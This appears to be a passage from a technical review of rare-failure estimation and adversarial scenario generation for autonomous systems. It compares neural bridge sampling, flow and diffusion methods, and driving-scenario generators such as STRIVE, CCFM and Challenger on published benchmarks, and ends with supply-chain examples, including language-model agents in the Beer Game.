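However, the flow does not learn the failure distribution, because Ding and colleagues add realism to risk instead of multiplying realism by failure. A dangerous scenario that never occurs in traffic can therefore keep a high weight because of the risk term r alone. In their test, the realism term removed many cyclists riding in the wrong direction, but the frequencies of the remaining collisions do not match those on the road.

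### Reaching rare failures in steps

*Neural bridge sampling* estimates p by going through a series of tilted distributions instead of trying to reach the failures at once. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use the capped tilt given above with a rising series of values β₀ = 0, β₁, β₂ and so on. Let ρₖ be the density at step k before rescaling, and Zₖ its integral. Z₀ is 1, and Zₖ falls towards p as βₖ grows, so

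p = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × (share of failures at the last step K).

In the example with x₁, Z is 0.0069 at β = 3, and 19.6% of the scenarios there are failures. Their product is 0.00135, the correct failure probability. If each step reduces Z by a factor of ten, estimating a failure probability of one in a million takes about six steps, and none of the ratios is hard to estimate.

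The algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw N scenarios from P and run them.
2. Choose the next β so that Z falls by roughly a fixed factor, which the losses already computed are enough to estimate.
3. Copy scenarios in proportion to their new weights, so the more dangerous ones multiply.
4. Spread the copies out with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a random walk that uses the gradients of the loss and of P.
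5. Train a flow Wₖ that turns the resulting scenarios into something close to a standard normal distribution.
6. Estimate the ratio Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁.
7. Repeat from step 2 until enough of the scenarios are failures.

Without the flow, the estimate in step 6 is

Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ ≈ (average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) at step k − 1) / (average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) at step k).

The estimate of the ratio uses scenarios from both steps, and it is more accurate when the two distributions overlap more. For two normal distributions whose means are four standard deviations apart, an estimate from 1,000 scenarios per step has a relative error of about 33%. A flow removes most of this error by first warping both distributions to look like a standard normal, so that they overlap almost completely. The warp does not change the ratio, because an invertible map preserves total probability.

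Sinha and colleagues prove that the relative squared error is at most 2KD/N, where K is the number of steps and D is larger when neighbouring distributions overlap less. K grows with the logarithm of 1/p, whereas the error of plain sampling grows with 1/p. The proof applies to large N and assumes that the random walk fully explores each distribution, which is a strong assumption when there are separate failure regions.

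The four methods compared used the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem. Multilevel splitting also works in steps, but it raises a hard threshold on the loss and does not use gradients. The errors below are averages of (estimate/p − 1)² over ten trials.

| System | Failure rate | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Tilted steps, no flow | Tilted steps with flow |
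|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable toy problem | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Car on a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.095 |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Racing agent A | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Racing agent B | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The rockets have to land within 15 m of the centre of a pad, and 100 numbers describe the wind gusts during the descent. For Rocket 1, an error of 0.010 means the estimate is typically within about 10% of the true rate. Plain sampling has an error of 1.10 because 50,000 flights contain only about one failure on average. Most of the improvement for this rocket came from the tilted steps and the gradients, since the version without the flow did nearly as well.

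The flow made a bigger difference for the car on a hill, a standard test problem in which a weak engine has to build up momentum. Other researchers had formally proved that a neural-network controller for it scores above 90 from every starting position in a given range, provided the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and the controller failed about once in 60,000 runs. The failure region is thin and strongly curved, and both stepwise methods without a flow did worse than plain sampling.

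The two racing agents drive on random tracks and have almost equal average scores, 903 and 899, but agent A fails catastrophically about 2.6 times as often as agent B. This simulator doesn't provide gradients, so Sinha and colleagues took them from a surrogate model. The largest errors with the flow are in the two rows for these agents. Those errors reflect only the variance of the estimates, because even 2 million plain runs were too few to measure the true failure rates precisely.

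Neural bridge sampling takes P as known, so these small errors leave out any error in P itself.

### Searching the latent space of a trained flow

Training a new flow at every step is expensive. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, train one flow G on ordinary simulation results and then look for a good Q among its latent inputs z. This simplifies the weights. If z has density φ under P and the tester draws it from a different density s, the densities of x = G(z) under P and Q contain the same determinant, which cancels:

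w = P(x)/Q(x) = φ(z)/s(z).

In the earlier model of the cyclist's speed, G(z) = 15e^(0.3z) km/h, speeds above 36.9 km/h correspond to z above 3. To estimate how often such speeds occur, a tester can draw z from a normal distribution centred on 3 and weight each sample by e^(−3z + 4.5), as in the example with x₁.

The latent space is also easier to search. Simulation results often form separate clusters or curved bands, and a normal distribution fitted to two clusters puts many samples in the empty space between them. The flow turns all the results into one round cloud, which mixtures of normal distributions can cover more easily.

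Kruse and colleagues tested this on a small wheeled robot, a racing car drifting round a corner and an F-16 fighter with an automatic system that pulls it out of a dive. They described each kind of failure with the smallest ellipsoid around a set of example failures. They then fitted Q with the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly samples scenarios, keeps those closest to failure and refits a mixture of normal distributions to them. Coverage is the fraction of real failures with a generated failure nearby.

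| System | Failure rate | Error in latent space | Error in original space | Coverage, latent | Coverage, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 3 variables | 0.0072 | +46% | −92% | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Racing car, 8 variables | 0.0062 | −4% | −96% | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| F-16, 12 variables | 0.0043 | −61% | −100% | 0.58 | 0.04 |

The latent search is clearly better in every row, but only the estimate for the racing car is accurate enough to use. The ellipsoids can include safe outcomes as well as failures, which may explain part of the overestimate for the robot.

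These failures are also too common for the method to show a practical advantage. Kruse and colleagues trained the F-16 flow on a million simulations, which at a failure rate of 0.0043 contain about 4,300 failures. Counting them would give p to within about 1.5%. The method would be more valuable for failures too rare to appear in the training data, but the estimate would then depend on how well the flow extrapolates.

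### Diffusion models that generate failures

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiFS, which uses a diffusion model to generate disturbances, such as sensor errors at every time step, that make a system fail. The model takes a desired loss as an input and first trains on random disturbances from P and the losses they cause. The tester then asks the model for disturbances with losses between the current threshold and the failure threshold c, and runs them in the simulator. Next, the tester raises the current threshold so that a fixed share of the new runs lies above it, 30% to 50% in the paper's tests. The model trains again on all runs to date with losses above the old threshold, and these steps repeat until the threshold reaches c. DiFS needs no gradients from the simulator.

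The test with the rarest failures was a lunar lander with noisy readings of its position and orientation, described by 400 numbers. It misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million attempts. To get real failures for comparison, Delecki and colleagues ran 2 billion plain simulations, which took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. DiFS had a budget of 100,000 runs, in which plain sampling would most likely have found no failures. After training, 67% of its samples were failures and their coverage was 0.88. A reinforcement-learning method produced failures 91% of the time, but its coverage was only 0.03. The cross-entropy method found no failures.

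In a test of the F-16 system with 1,200 numbers per scenario, 69% of the DiFS samples were failures and the coverage was 0.98, compared with 0.34 for the cross-entropy method. The DiFS results are good for such large scenarios, and much better than those from mixtures of normal distributions.

DiFS does not estimate p, though. The failure probabilities in these experiments all came from plain sampling. An importance weight requires the density Q(x), which a noisy diffusion sampler does not give directly, although the probability-flow equation could supply an approximation. DiFS also trains on its own earlier samples without reweighting them, so it does not guarantee the right proportions of different failures. The evidence that the proportions are right comes from comparing the samples with real failures, and a tester could not do this for a system whose failures are too rare to collect by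 plain sampling.

Later studies have applied the approach to driving. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model to generate observation errors that lead to collisions and evaluates it with the same measures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports a second network that imitates a 1,000-step diffusion model in one step, making sampling about 89 times faster. In three of its four junction scenarios, the second network's samples matched the real failures about as well as the original model's did. But only 0.5% to 1.6% of the original model's samples were failures in three of the scenarios, and 21% were in the fourth. These rates are far lower than those DiFS achieved in its tests.

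### Newer methods

Recent work on estimating p tries to keep the importance weights from becoming extremely large. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) first fits a mixture of normal distributions under constraints that keep it stable. It then trains a flow that starts from this mixture instead of a single normal distribution, so the flow only has to refine a distribution that already covers the failures reasonably well.

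FAMIS, the method in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026), sends several normal distributions through one shared flow. It includes a term that pushes the components apart so that they do not all settle on the same failure region. During training, it also draws some scenarios from a very broad distribution to look for failures that the flow has missed. The tester needs only the simulator's outputs, not its gradients.

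In a test problem with 100 variables and a failure probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, estimates from FAMIS varied by about 6% between repetitions. Each estimate took 72,000 runs, while plain sampling would need about 800 million for the same precision. At ten seconds per run, each FAMIS estimate would take just over eight days on one machine. With 300 variables, the estimates varied by 13%.

A harder problem has a funnel-shaped P, in which one variable controls the spread of all the others. With 50 other variables, FAMIS gave 1.36 × 10⁻⁵, very close to the true 1.37 × 10⁻⁵. REIN, a method from 2024 with a single flow, averaged 3.0 × 10⁻⁶. Its average logarithmic error of 6.05 means that individual estimates were typically off by a factor of about 400, so a few much larger ones must account for most of the average. This is the pattern that exploding weights produce. (Helal and Elvira instead describe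 REIN's estimates as stable but biased, and list a variation of 3.3%. That figure is incompatible with the logarithmic error and may be a ratio rather than a percentage.)

FAMIS still requires the tester to choose the number of mixture components, which they may not be able to do well. In a two-variable problem with four separate failure regions, the relative error was 49% with two components and 2% with four. Helal and Elvira say the number is easy to choose when the number of failure regions is known, but finding those regions is often the purpose of the test. The final estimate also uses only the learned mixture, not the broad distribution, so nothing limits the weights if the mixture has missed a region. Drawing some of the final scenarios from P would limit them.

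All of their test problems are mathematical formulas with known failure regions. These are useful for checking an estimate, but they lack the sudden decisions and random variation between identical runs that make driving simulators difficult. For this group of methods, the strongest evidence on simulated machines still comes from Sinha and colleagues (2020), whose problems had p between about 10⁻⁵ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

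Khandait and colleagues had mixed results with falsification. Their method, DiffTilt, trains a diffusion model on up to 4,000 simulated runs and uses a neural-network score to steer it towards failures. It then runs only the selected candidates in the simulator, which rejects any false failures caused by the generator's errors. They compared DiffTilt with FReaK, an established tool that approximates the system with a simpler model and searches that model for failures.

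On an automatic gearbox, FReaK found violations of all ten requirements in every trial, usually within a few runs, while DiffTilt never found a violation for three of them. Two of those three concern how long a gear stays engaged. Gears change in jumps, so many different inputs have the same loss and the gradient gives no direction.

DiffTilt did better than FReaK on some longer tests. To find a violation of the requirement that five cars in a line keep their distance, it needed 10 to 18 simulator runs on average, compared with 110.5 for FReaK. These counts leave out the runs used to train the diffusion model, although the tester can reuse that model for other requirements on the same system. In a tractor-trailer test, where the "failure" to find was a successful manoeuvre into a target position, DiffTilt succeeded in every trial of all six set-ups. FReaK did about as well in the two parking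 set-ups, where walls left little room to move, but succeeded in only some trials of the other four.

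## What have flow-based generators shown in tests of driving systems?

Most experiments with learned scenario generators involve driving. In a typical test, researchers take a few seconds of recorded traffic, change how some of the other cars behave, and check whether the *planner*, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path, still avoids a crash. Many studies use nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each. Many also use STRIVE, a 2022 method that searches for crashes without a flow, as a baseline.

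### Crashes that no driver could avoid

In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2022) built STRIVE on a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks. One network compresses each car's movements into a short latent code, and the other turns codes back into movements. STRIVE keeps the first two seconds of a recorded scene, then adjusts the codes of every car except the tested one so that one of them hits the tested car in the next six seconds.

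The search reduces the distance between the tested car and whichever car is closest to hitting it, and penalizes codes that are improbable or far from the original ones. This is close to the pointwise problem behind the transport map, solved in latent space for one scene at a time. The recordings contain no collisions, so a large penalty made it hard for any car to crash. Rempe and colleagues therefore nearly remove the penalties for the car that is about to collide. Its motion must still follow a model of steering and braking, and it is penalized separately for leaving the road.

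STRIVE treats the planner as a black box. It uses the VAE's prediction of the tested car as a surrogate for the planner, and keeps correcting this prediction to match what the planner does. A scene with ten cars takes six to seven minutes. A comparison method that instead estimated gradients from repeated runs was about 40 times slower.

The main test used a simple rule-based planner that follows lanes but cannot change lanes. A filter picked out fewer than 500 promising scenes from 1,200. The planner crashed in 1.2% of these scenes before STRIVE modified them and in 27.4% afterward.

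A crash counts against a planner only if a better planner could have avoided it. Suppose a car passes a parked van at 40 km/h and a cyclist rides out 6 m ahead. With half a second to react and hard braking at 8 m/s², the car needs about 13 m to stop. If it has no room to swerve, every planner crashes, and the engineer doesn't learn which planner is better or what to repair. Unsolvable scenes like this also hide differences between planners. If one planner crashes in 10 of 50 solvable scenes and another in 30, the second crashes three times as often. Adding 50 unsolvable scenes changes the rates to 60% and 80%. Tuning a planner on unsolvable scenes may also make it too cautious everywhere without preventing any of those crashes.

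STRIVE therefore runs a second search after each crash, keeping the other cars on their new paths and looking for a path that would have taken the tested car to safety. It discards the scene if it finds none. For the rule-based planner, 86.8% of the crashes passed this check, so about 24% of the promising scenes gave a useful crash. The check is generous because the search uses the other cars' future paths, which a driver doesn't know. The result also depends on where the scene starts, because the tested car can slow down in time if the scene starts well before the van but not if it starts right beside it.

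Tuning the planner's parameters could not prevent most of the head-on crashes and crashes from behind, because the planner could not leave its lane without a new function. Tuning on the generated scenes reduced the crash rate in other generated scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it in ordinary traffic from 4.6% to 6.0%. When the planner used a second set of parameters only after recognising danger, the rate was 54.3% in generated scenes and stayed at 4.6% in ordinary traffic.

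### Learning danger from recordings

In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a method from the self-driving company Waabi that learns from examples of dangerous traffic rather than searching for collisions. They argue that real road users are not trying to crash into anyone, and that a search for collisions neglects near misses.

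Gong and colleagues first train a VAE on ordinary and dangerous scenes together. From the map and the cars' recent movements, the VAE produces a code Z₀ for each car, which usually leads to ordinary driving. Given the cars' later movements as well, it can compute a code Z₁ that reproduces them. The researchers then freeze the VAE and train a flow on dangerous scenes only. They use flow matching, with Z₀ replacing random noise as the starting point and Z₁ replacing the recorded scenario as the endpoint.

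The flow turns codes that the VAE would normally propose into codes for dangerous futures. It is a transport map from ordinary to dangerous traffic, but it is trained without a planner or a loss ℓ(θ, x). A tester can stop the flow halfway to get a milder scene, or choose one of three labels for the level of danger.

Dangerous recordings are scarce, and Gong and colleagues found about 500 in the company's driving logs, including abrupt cut-ins and hard braking. They added 10,000 ordinary recordings and about 10,000 simulated scenes in which a scripted car either cuts in or brakes hard. Most of the dangerous examples therefore show one of two manoeuvres that people chose in advance, so the data has some of the same limits as a hand-written list of scenarios.

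About 100 of the real dangerous scenes, a fifth of the total, were held out for the evaluation. A near miss is a scene in which the car comes within three seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead but does not hit it.

| Method | Near misses | Vehicles that collide | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE alone | 22.9% | 0.7% | 5.71 |
| VAE trained only on dangerous scenes | 31.2% | 0.8% | 7.32 |
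| STRIVE | 30.2% | 7.0% | 7.22 |
| Flow-VAE | 45.8% | 1.6% | 6.51 |

With so few scenes, each near-miss rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so Flow-VAE's lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. The measure also favours Flow-VAE, because STRIVE aims for collisions, and a collision is not a near miss. Without the danger label, the flow's rate drops to 31.9%, about the same as STRIVE's, so most of the lead depends on the label. (Gong and colleagues also give a median closest time to collision of 2.2 seconds. A median below three seconds would put more than half the scenes within the near-miss limit, so the two figures probably cover different sets of scenes.)

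The mix of training data mattered as much as the design. The near-miss rate was 58.3% when 40% to 60% of the dangerous training examples were real, compared with 39.5% when all were simulated and 35.4% when all were real.

Gong and colleagues do not name a planner under test. They describe the traffic that the generator produces, but not how any particular driving software would handle it.

### Faster generation

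A closed-loop test needs new movements for the other cars every half second or so, and a diffusion model may take 100 denoising steps each time. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a single step instead, with a network that learns the average velocity over the whole path from noise to result. In the earlier example with velocity 0.693x, a point moves from 10 to 20, so its average velocity is 10 and one step gives the exact answer. One Euler step would give 16.9 because it uses the velocity at the start.

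The flow produces a series of accelerations and turning rates, which a vehicle model converts into a path. RiskFlow then takes 30 small gradient steps to bring selected cars closer to their nearest neighbours, with a penalty for leaving the road. It selects the cars beforehand by how soon they might collide.

On 100 nuScenes scenes, RiskFlow took an average of 48.6 seconds per scene. On the same graphics card, the diffusion methods took longer, with CTG at 1.7 minutes, CCDiff at 3.8 minutes and CTG++ at 18 minutes. With five selected cars, RiskFlow also had the best realism score, at 0.74. STRIVE scored 0.32, and the others scored between 0.54 and 0.64.

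The evidence that RiskFlow steers traffic into danger is much weaker. With five selected cars, the flow alone, which doesn't try to cause a crash, produced a collision in 49% of the scenes. Pushing the cars towards each other reduced this to 45%, and the full method produced collisions in 46%. The flow alone also had the highest collision rate of the four flow versions for every other number of selected cars. With the road penalty in place, the push added only one or two collisions per 100 scenes, which could easily be chance.

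Most of these collisions therefore seem to come from errors in imitating ordinary traffic. The study by Li, Lan and colleagues supports the claims about speed and smoother driving, but it does not show that RiskFlow can find a planner's failures, because they count collisions between any two vehicles and do not name a planner under test.

### Crash type as a constraint

In *CCFM*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) test planners using collision-constrained flow matching, which treats a chosen type of crash as a condition that the adversary's path must satisfy.

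At each replanning step, a selector considers every other car and four types of crash: rear-end, side, cut-in and head-on. It scores each combination by the car's distance, its angle to the tested car and the road layout, and picks the best one. The flow then generates the adversary's accelerations and turning rates, a, in 20 steps. Three numbers, h(a), measure how far the plan falls short of the intended crash in contact point, angle and closing speed. After each flow step, CCFM corrects the plan by

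a ← a − 0.8 Jᵀ(JJᵀ + 0.0001 I)⁻¹ h(a),

where J contains the derivatives of h and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the cars would miss by 4 m, and each extra unit of acceleration closes 2 m of the gap. The formula adds 1.6 units and leaves a gap of 0.8 m. CCFM then blends the corrected plan with the original noise z, as t·a + (1 − t)·z, so the corrections have little effect at first and their full effect at the end.

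The guaranteed collision control described by Li, Liang and colleagues constrains the adversary's plan, but doesn't guarantee that the cars will collide. The planned crash is always 0.5 to 1 second ahead, and the tested car can brake or swerve before then. Often the adversary can't physically reach the planned contact point. Even in scenes that ended in a collision, the point was out of reach 73% of the time when the target was a side crash. The adversary causes collisions by replanning every half second.

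The main comparison used eight-second nuScenes tests of the same kind of lane-following planner as in STRIVE. SAFE-SIM is a diffusion method that nudges an adversary towards a collision.

| Method | Tested car crashes | Share of crashes at its rear | Average relative speed at impact | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDiff | 4.0% | 26.6% | 0.3 m/s | 181 s |
| STRIVE | 20.8% | 18.4% | 1.9 m/s | 466 s |
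| SAFE-SIM | 25.8% | 10.2% | 0.8 m/s | 129 s |
| CCFM | 46.4% | 50.5% | 2.8 m/s | 123 s |

CCFM causes by far the most crashes, but in half of them the tested car is hit at the rear. Excluding rear crashes, the crash rate is 23% for both CCFM and SAFE-SIM. In STRIVE's experiments, crashes from behind were the most likely to be unsolvable, often because the following driver was negligent. Some rear crashes are still the planner's fault, such as when it brakes for no reason. Li, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

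The best sign that the scenes measure something about the planner is that crash rates differed across three planners. The rate was 51.6% for a standard car-following rule, 46.4% for the lane-following planner and 36.1% for PDM, a planner with explicit collision avoidance, so at least some of the crashes must be avoidable. On a second dataset, nuPlan, the lane-following planner crashed in 83.1% of eight-second tests and 95.2% of 20-second tests, rates so high that they leave little room to tell planners apart.

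The type of crash matched the selector's choice in 84.3% of cases. The match rate fell when Li, Liang and colleagues fixed the type in advance instead of letting the selector choose it, to 70.7% of crashes for rear-end, 16.4% for head-on, 14.5% for side and 4.6% for cut-in. With the target fixed at cut-in, 40% of scenes ended in a crash, so a tester who wants cut-in crashes would get one in only about 2% of scenes.

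CCFM's hard constraint produced more collisions than soft guidance applied to the same flow model. The flow alone produced collisions with the tested car in 8.2% of scenes, compared with 10.2% with guidance modelled on SAFE-SIM's and 46.4% with CCFM's corrections. However, SAFE-SIM itself reached 25.8%, so the guided flow may be a weak example of soft guidance.

### A diffusion model that tests camera-based driving

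The generators above supply the positions and speeds of other road users, so they don't test whether a driving system can recognise them. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion models to test software that works from camera images.

Challenger picks one car at random and samples a batch of paths for it from a diffusion model of normal driving. A vehicle model makes the paths physically possible, and a score rewards close encounters with the tested car but penalises collisions and leaving the road. Challenger adds noise to the best paths, denoises them to get variations, and repeats. A second diffusion model turns the finished scene into video from six cameras. In the 2026 conference version, Xu, Li and colleagues explain that they keep a scene only if the tested car could get through it on its originally recorded path, so each scene comes with a known safe path.

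The tests covered four research models that plan directly from images, producing a path for the next three seconds. The figures are the average shares of planned paths that hit something.

| Model | Original video | Same scenes, artificial video | Scenes with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

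The artificial video of ordinary scenes is the fairer baseline, because it shares any flaws in the generated images. The adversary raises the collision rate to between 7 and 19 times this baseline. However, these collisions occur only in the models' plans. The models never drive the car, so they can't correct a bad plan half a second later, and the rates can't be read as crash rates.

In one scene, the adversary overtakes on the right and UniAD fails to give way because it predicts that the car will turn right. Xu, Li and colleagues think it learned this from training data in which cars in the right-hand lane usually turned. Scenes that made one model fail often made the others fail too, although the search for adversarial paths did not use any of the models.

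### Should the adversary know the planner?

These methods differ in how much the adversary depends on the system under test. At one extreme, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAF*, trained an early flow against a simulated car. The car brakes for any obstacle that its radar detects, so an adversary can succeed only by emerging from behind something. They rewarded the flow when another road user came within a small distance of the car. Since this reward jumps between 0 and 1, they estimated its gradient from many simulated runs. They also gave the flow a diagram of causes, such as a parked car blocking the view of a pedestrian. With the diagram, 83% of the scenes at a pedestrian crossing ended in a collision, compared with 35% for a basic version of the flow.

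| Method | Source of the danger | System under test |
|---|---|---|
| CausalAF | Training against the tested car | Rule-based car in a 2D simulator |
| STRIVE | Search against the planner | Rule-based planner, and a replay of the recorded path |
| CCFM | Constraint relative to the planner's path | Three research planners |
| Challenger | Search near the recorded path | Four camera-based research models |
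| RiskFlow | Push towards the nearest vehicle | None named |
| Flow-VAE | Recorded and scripted dangerous scenes | None named |

The argument for optimising against the planner is that software makes mistakes that human drivers don't. Recordings of dangerous driving show situations that were hard for human drivers, and a generator trained on them produces the same kind of scene whichever planner is being tested. By contrast, STRIVE, which optimises against the planner, generated crashes that exposed one planner's inability to change lanes.

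The evidence that STRIVE's adversaries drive unrealistically is weaker than Gong and colleagues suggest. In their test, Flow-VAE matched real dangerous driving better than STRIVE did in speed and acceleration, but the differences were small, and STRIVE was closer in jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. STRIVE's collision rate was higher because it is designed to produce collisions. Realism seems to depend more on the limits placed on the search than on the search itself. When Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that had no learned traffic model, STRIVE's adversaries accelerated half as hard and left the drivable area in 10.8% of scenes instead of 16.5%.

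The better choice depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer looking for faults in one planner should optimise scenes against it, then check whether each crash is plausible. Someone comparing several planners needs scenes produced without using any of them, because scenes optimised against one planner exaggerate its weaknesses relative to the others. A search could also start from Flow-VAE's dangerous scenes instead of ordinary traffic, and would need smaller changes to cause a failure. None of these studies tried this combination.

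### What the scores leave out

The collision rate looks like the simplest measure, but STRIVE's own rate varies widely because each study counts something different.

| Study | STRIVE's collision rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rempe and colleagues | 27.4% | Promising scenes in which the tested car crashes |
| Li, Liang and colleagues | 20.8% | Scenes in which the adversary and the tested car collide |
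| Li, Lan and colleagues | About 53% | Scenes in which any two vehicles collide |
| Gong and colleagues | 7.0% | Vehicles that collide, averaged over scenes |

The 53% figure is converted from a "controllability score" of 0.86, which Li, Lan and colleagues report for STRIVE instead of a collision rate. Their scores run from 0 for the lowest collision rate in the study to 1 for the highest. Based on RiskFlow's raw rates, 0 corresponds to about 34% and 1 to about 56%, so even a method that scores 0 produces a collision in about a third of its scenes. All of these rates count collisions regardless of who was at fault.

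Realism is harder to measure. Displacement error is the average distance between the generated paths and the recorded ones. A dangerous scene has to depart from a recording of ordinary traffic, so a plausible emergency stop can score as badly as an implausible swerve. The error is a better measure of realism in Gong and colleagues' test, where the recordings show dangerous scenes.

Another measure compares histograms of acceleration and jerk with those of real traffic. It doesn't account for context, so hard braking at a red light and hard braking on an empty road count the same. It can also hide an adversary's absurd driving, because one car in 20 contributes only 5% of the data. Li, Liang and colleagues exclude the adversary from their main realism figures and report it separately. Their adversary left the road in 10.0% of the scenes that ended in a crash, compared with 8.7% for SAFE-SIM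 and 11.2% for STRIVE.

The off-road rate includes obvious errors such as driving across a pavement, but it can miss a car on the wrong side of the road. The studies also define the rate differently. Li, Liang and colleagues count scenes in which a car leaves the road, while Li, Lan and colleagues measure the share of time that cars spend off it.

Combined scores are also a problem because they depend on which methods are compared. CCFM has the same off-road rate (5.4%) and histogram distance (0.78) in three of the paper's comparisons, but its realism score is 0.72 in one, 0.71 in another and a perfect 1.00 in the third.

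Run time per useful failure matters more to a tester than run time per scene. Dividing the run time per scene by the crash rate gives about 4 minutes per crash for CCFM, 8 for SAFE-SIM and 37 for STRIVE. If crashes at the rear don't count, CCFM and SAFE-SIM both need about 9 minutes per crash.

### Research software only

None of these studies reports a test of a driving system in commercial service. Rempe and colleagues used a rule-based planner as a stand-in for real ones because such planners were still the norm in practice in 2022. Xu, Li and colleagues used Challenger to test camera-based models, which are closer to a complete driving system, but they ran these tests only in open loop. Li, Liang and colleagues leave tests of complete driving systems to future work. Researchers have already used other search methods to test Baidu's Apollo, a much more complete driving system, in simulation,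 so a similar test with a flow-based adversary looks technically feasible.

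## How far has the method come in supply chains, power grids and finance?

This kind of testing is at an earlier stage outside driving. Dai and colleagues propose adversarial flow models for autonomous supply chains, hospitals and power grids, but they report no experiments. Other researchers have run experiments in some of these sectors, but most of those experiments lack either an optimised adversary or an autonomous controller.

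### A supply chain worked out by hand

The most detailed proposal is the factory and distribution centre mentioned earlier. In period t, customers order Dₜ units, the factory can make up to Kₜ, and goods that leave it take Lₜ periods to arrive. The policy makes mₜ units and ships yₜ, knowing only what has happened so far. If I is the factory's stock, J the centre's stock and B the backlog of unfilled orders, two balances must hold:

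Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ + mₜ − yₜ, with mₜ ≤ Kₜ and yₜ ≤ Iₜ + mₜ,

Jₜ₊₁ − Bₜ₊₁ = Jₜ − Bₜ + aₜ − Dₜ.

Here aₜ is the amount that arrives at the centre in period t. J and B can't both be positive, so the centre never keeps stock while customers wait. The loss is the total cost of production, storage and backlog. The adversary may shift only the distribution of D, K and L.

Suppose the factory starts with 10 units and the centre with 20. Making a unit costs 2, storing it costs 1 per period, and each unfilled order costs 10 per period. The policy is to ship the number of units customers ordered in the previous period (10 in the period before the start) and, where possible, keep 10 units at the factory. The factory can make up to 12 units per period. In the ordinary scenario, customers order 10 units per period and deliveries take one period. Each period costs 40, so three cost 120.

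Now the adversary raises demand to 14 in periods 2 and 3 and makes every delivery take two periods. Stocks and backlog are the amounts at the end of each period.

| Period | Demand | Made | Shipped | Arrived | Factory stock | Centre stock | Backlog | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 70 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 112 |

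The cost rises to 222. All 62 units that existed at the start or were produced later are accounted for. Customers have 30, the factory has 8 and 24 are in transit.

Either change alone would have lowered the cost, to 110 with the higher demand or 100 with the slower deliveries, because the centre would store less and no customer would have to wait. As with the franc loans, testing one change at a time would miss the danger.

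The same effect would mislead a gradient-based adversary. In the ordinary scenario, one extra order in period 3 lowers the cost by 1, so a step that raises the cost reduces demand and moves towards a surplus instead of a shortage. Delivery times are whole numbers, so they have no gradient. A better loss would be the negative of the lowest value of J − B, which rises as the centre gets closer to running out.

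The length of the test also affects which scenario looks worst. If the adversary also cuts capacity to 8 in periods 2 and 3, the cost falls from 222 to 202, because the factory spends less on production and the missing goods would not have reached customers by period 3. An adversary that maximises the cost over three periods would therefore not cut capacity, even if a long production cut would do great harm later.

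Dai and colleagues then choose the policy with the lowest worst-case expected cost. They also suggest limiting the probability of a backlog in any period, even under the worst distribution. They do not solve the problem for any particular supply chain. Their hospital proposal is less specific and has no equations or results. In it, the adversary would shift patient arrivals, case severity and treatment times, while the system under test sets staffing, bed allocation and triage thresholds.

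### Agents that run a supply chain

Closed-loop simulations of autonomous supply chains exist. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had language models play the Beer Game, a classic exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order or produce. In the best set-up, the models' average costs were up to 80% lower than those of student teams.

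The models' consistency was less impressive. With many older models, total costs varied by 13% to 46% of the mean across identical runs. Orders varied between runs even when customer demand was the same, and the variation grew from the retailer up to the factory. Long and colleagues reduced extreme orders with further training or simple limits, such as a fixed budget for each agent.

These experiments measure the agents' own randomness and do not search for damaging scenarios. Such a search would have to run each scenario repeatedly, as is also necessary with unreliable driving simulators.

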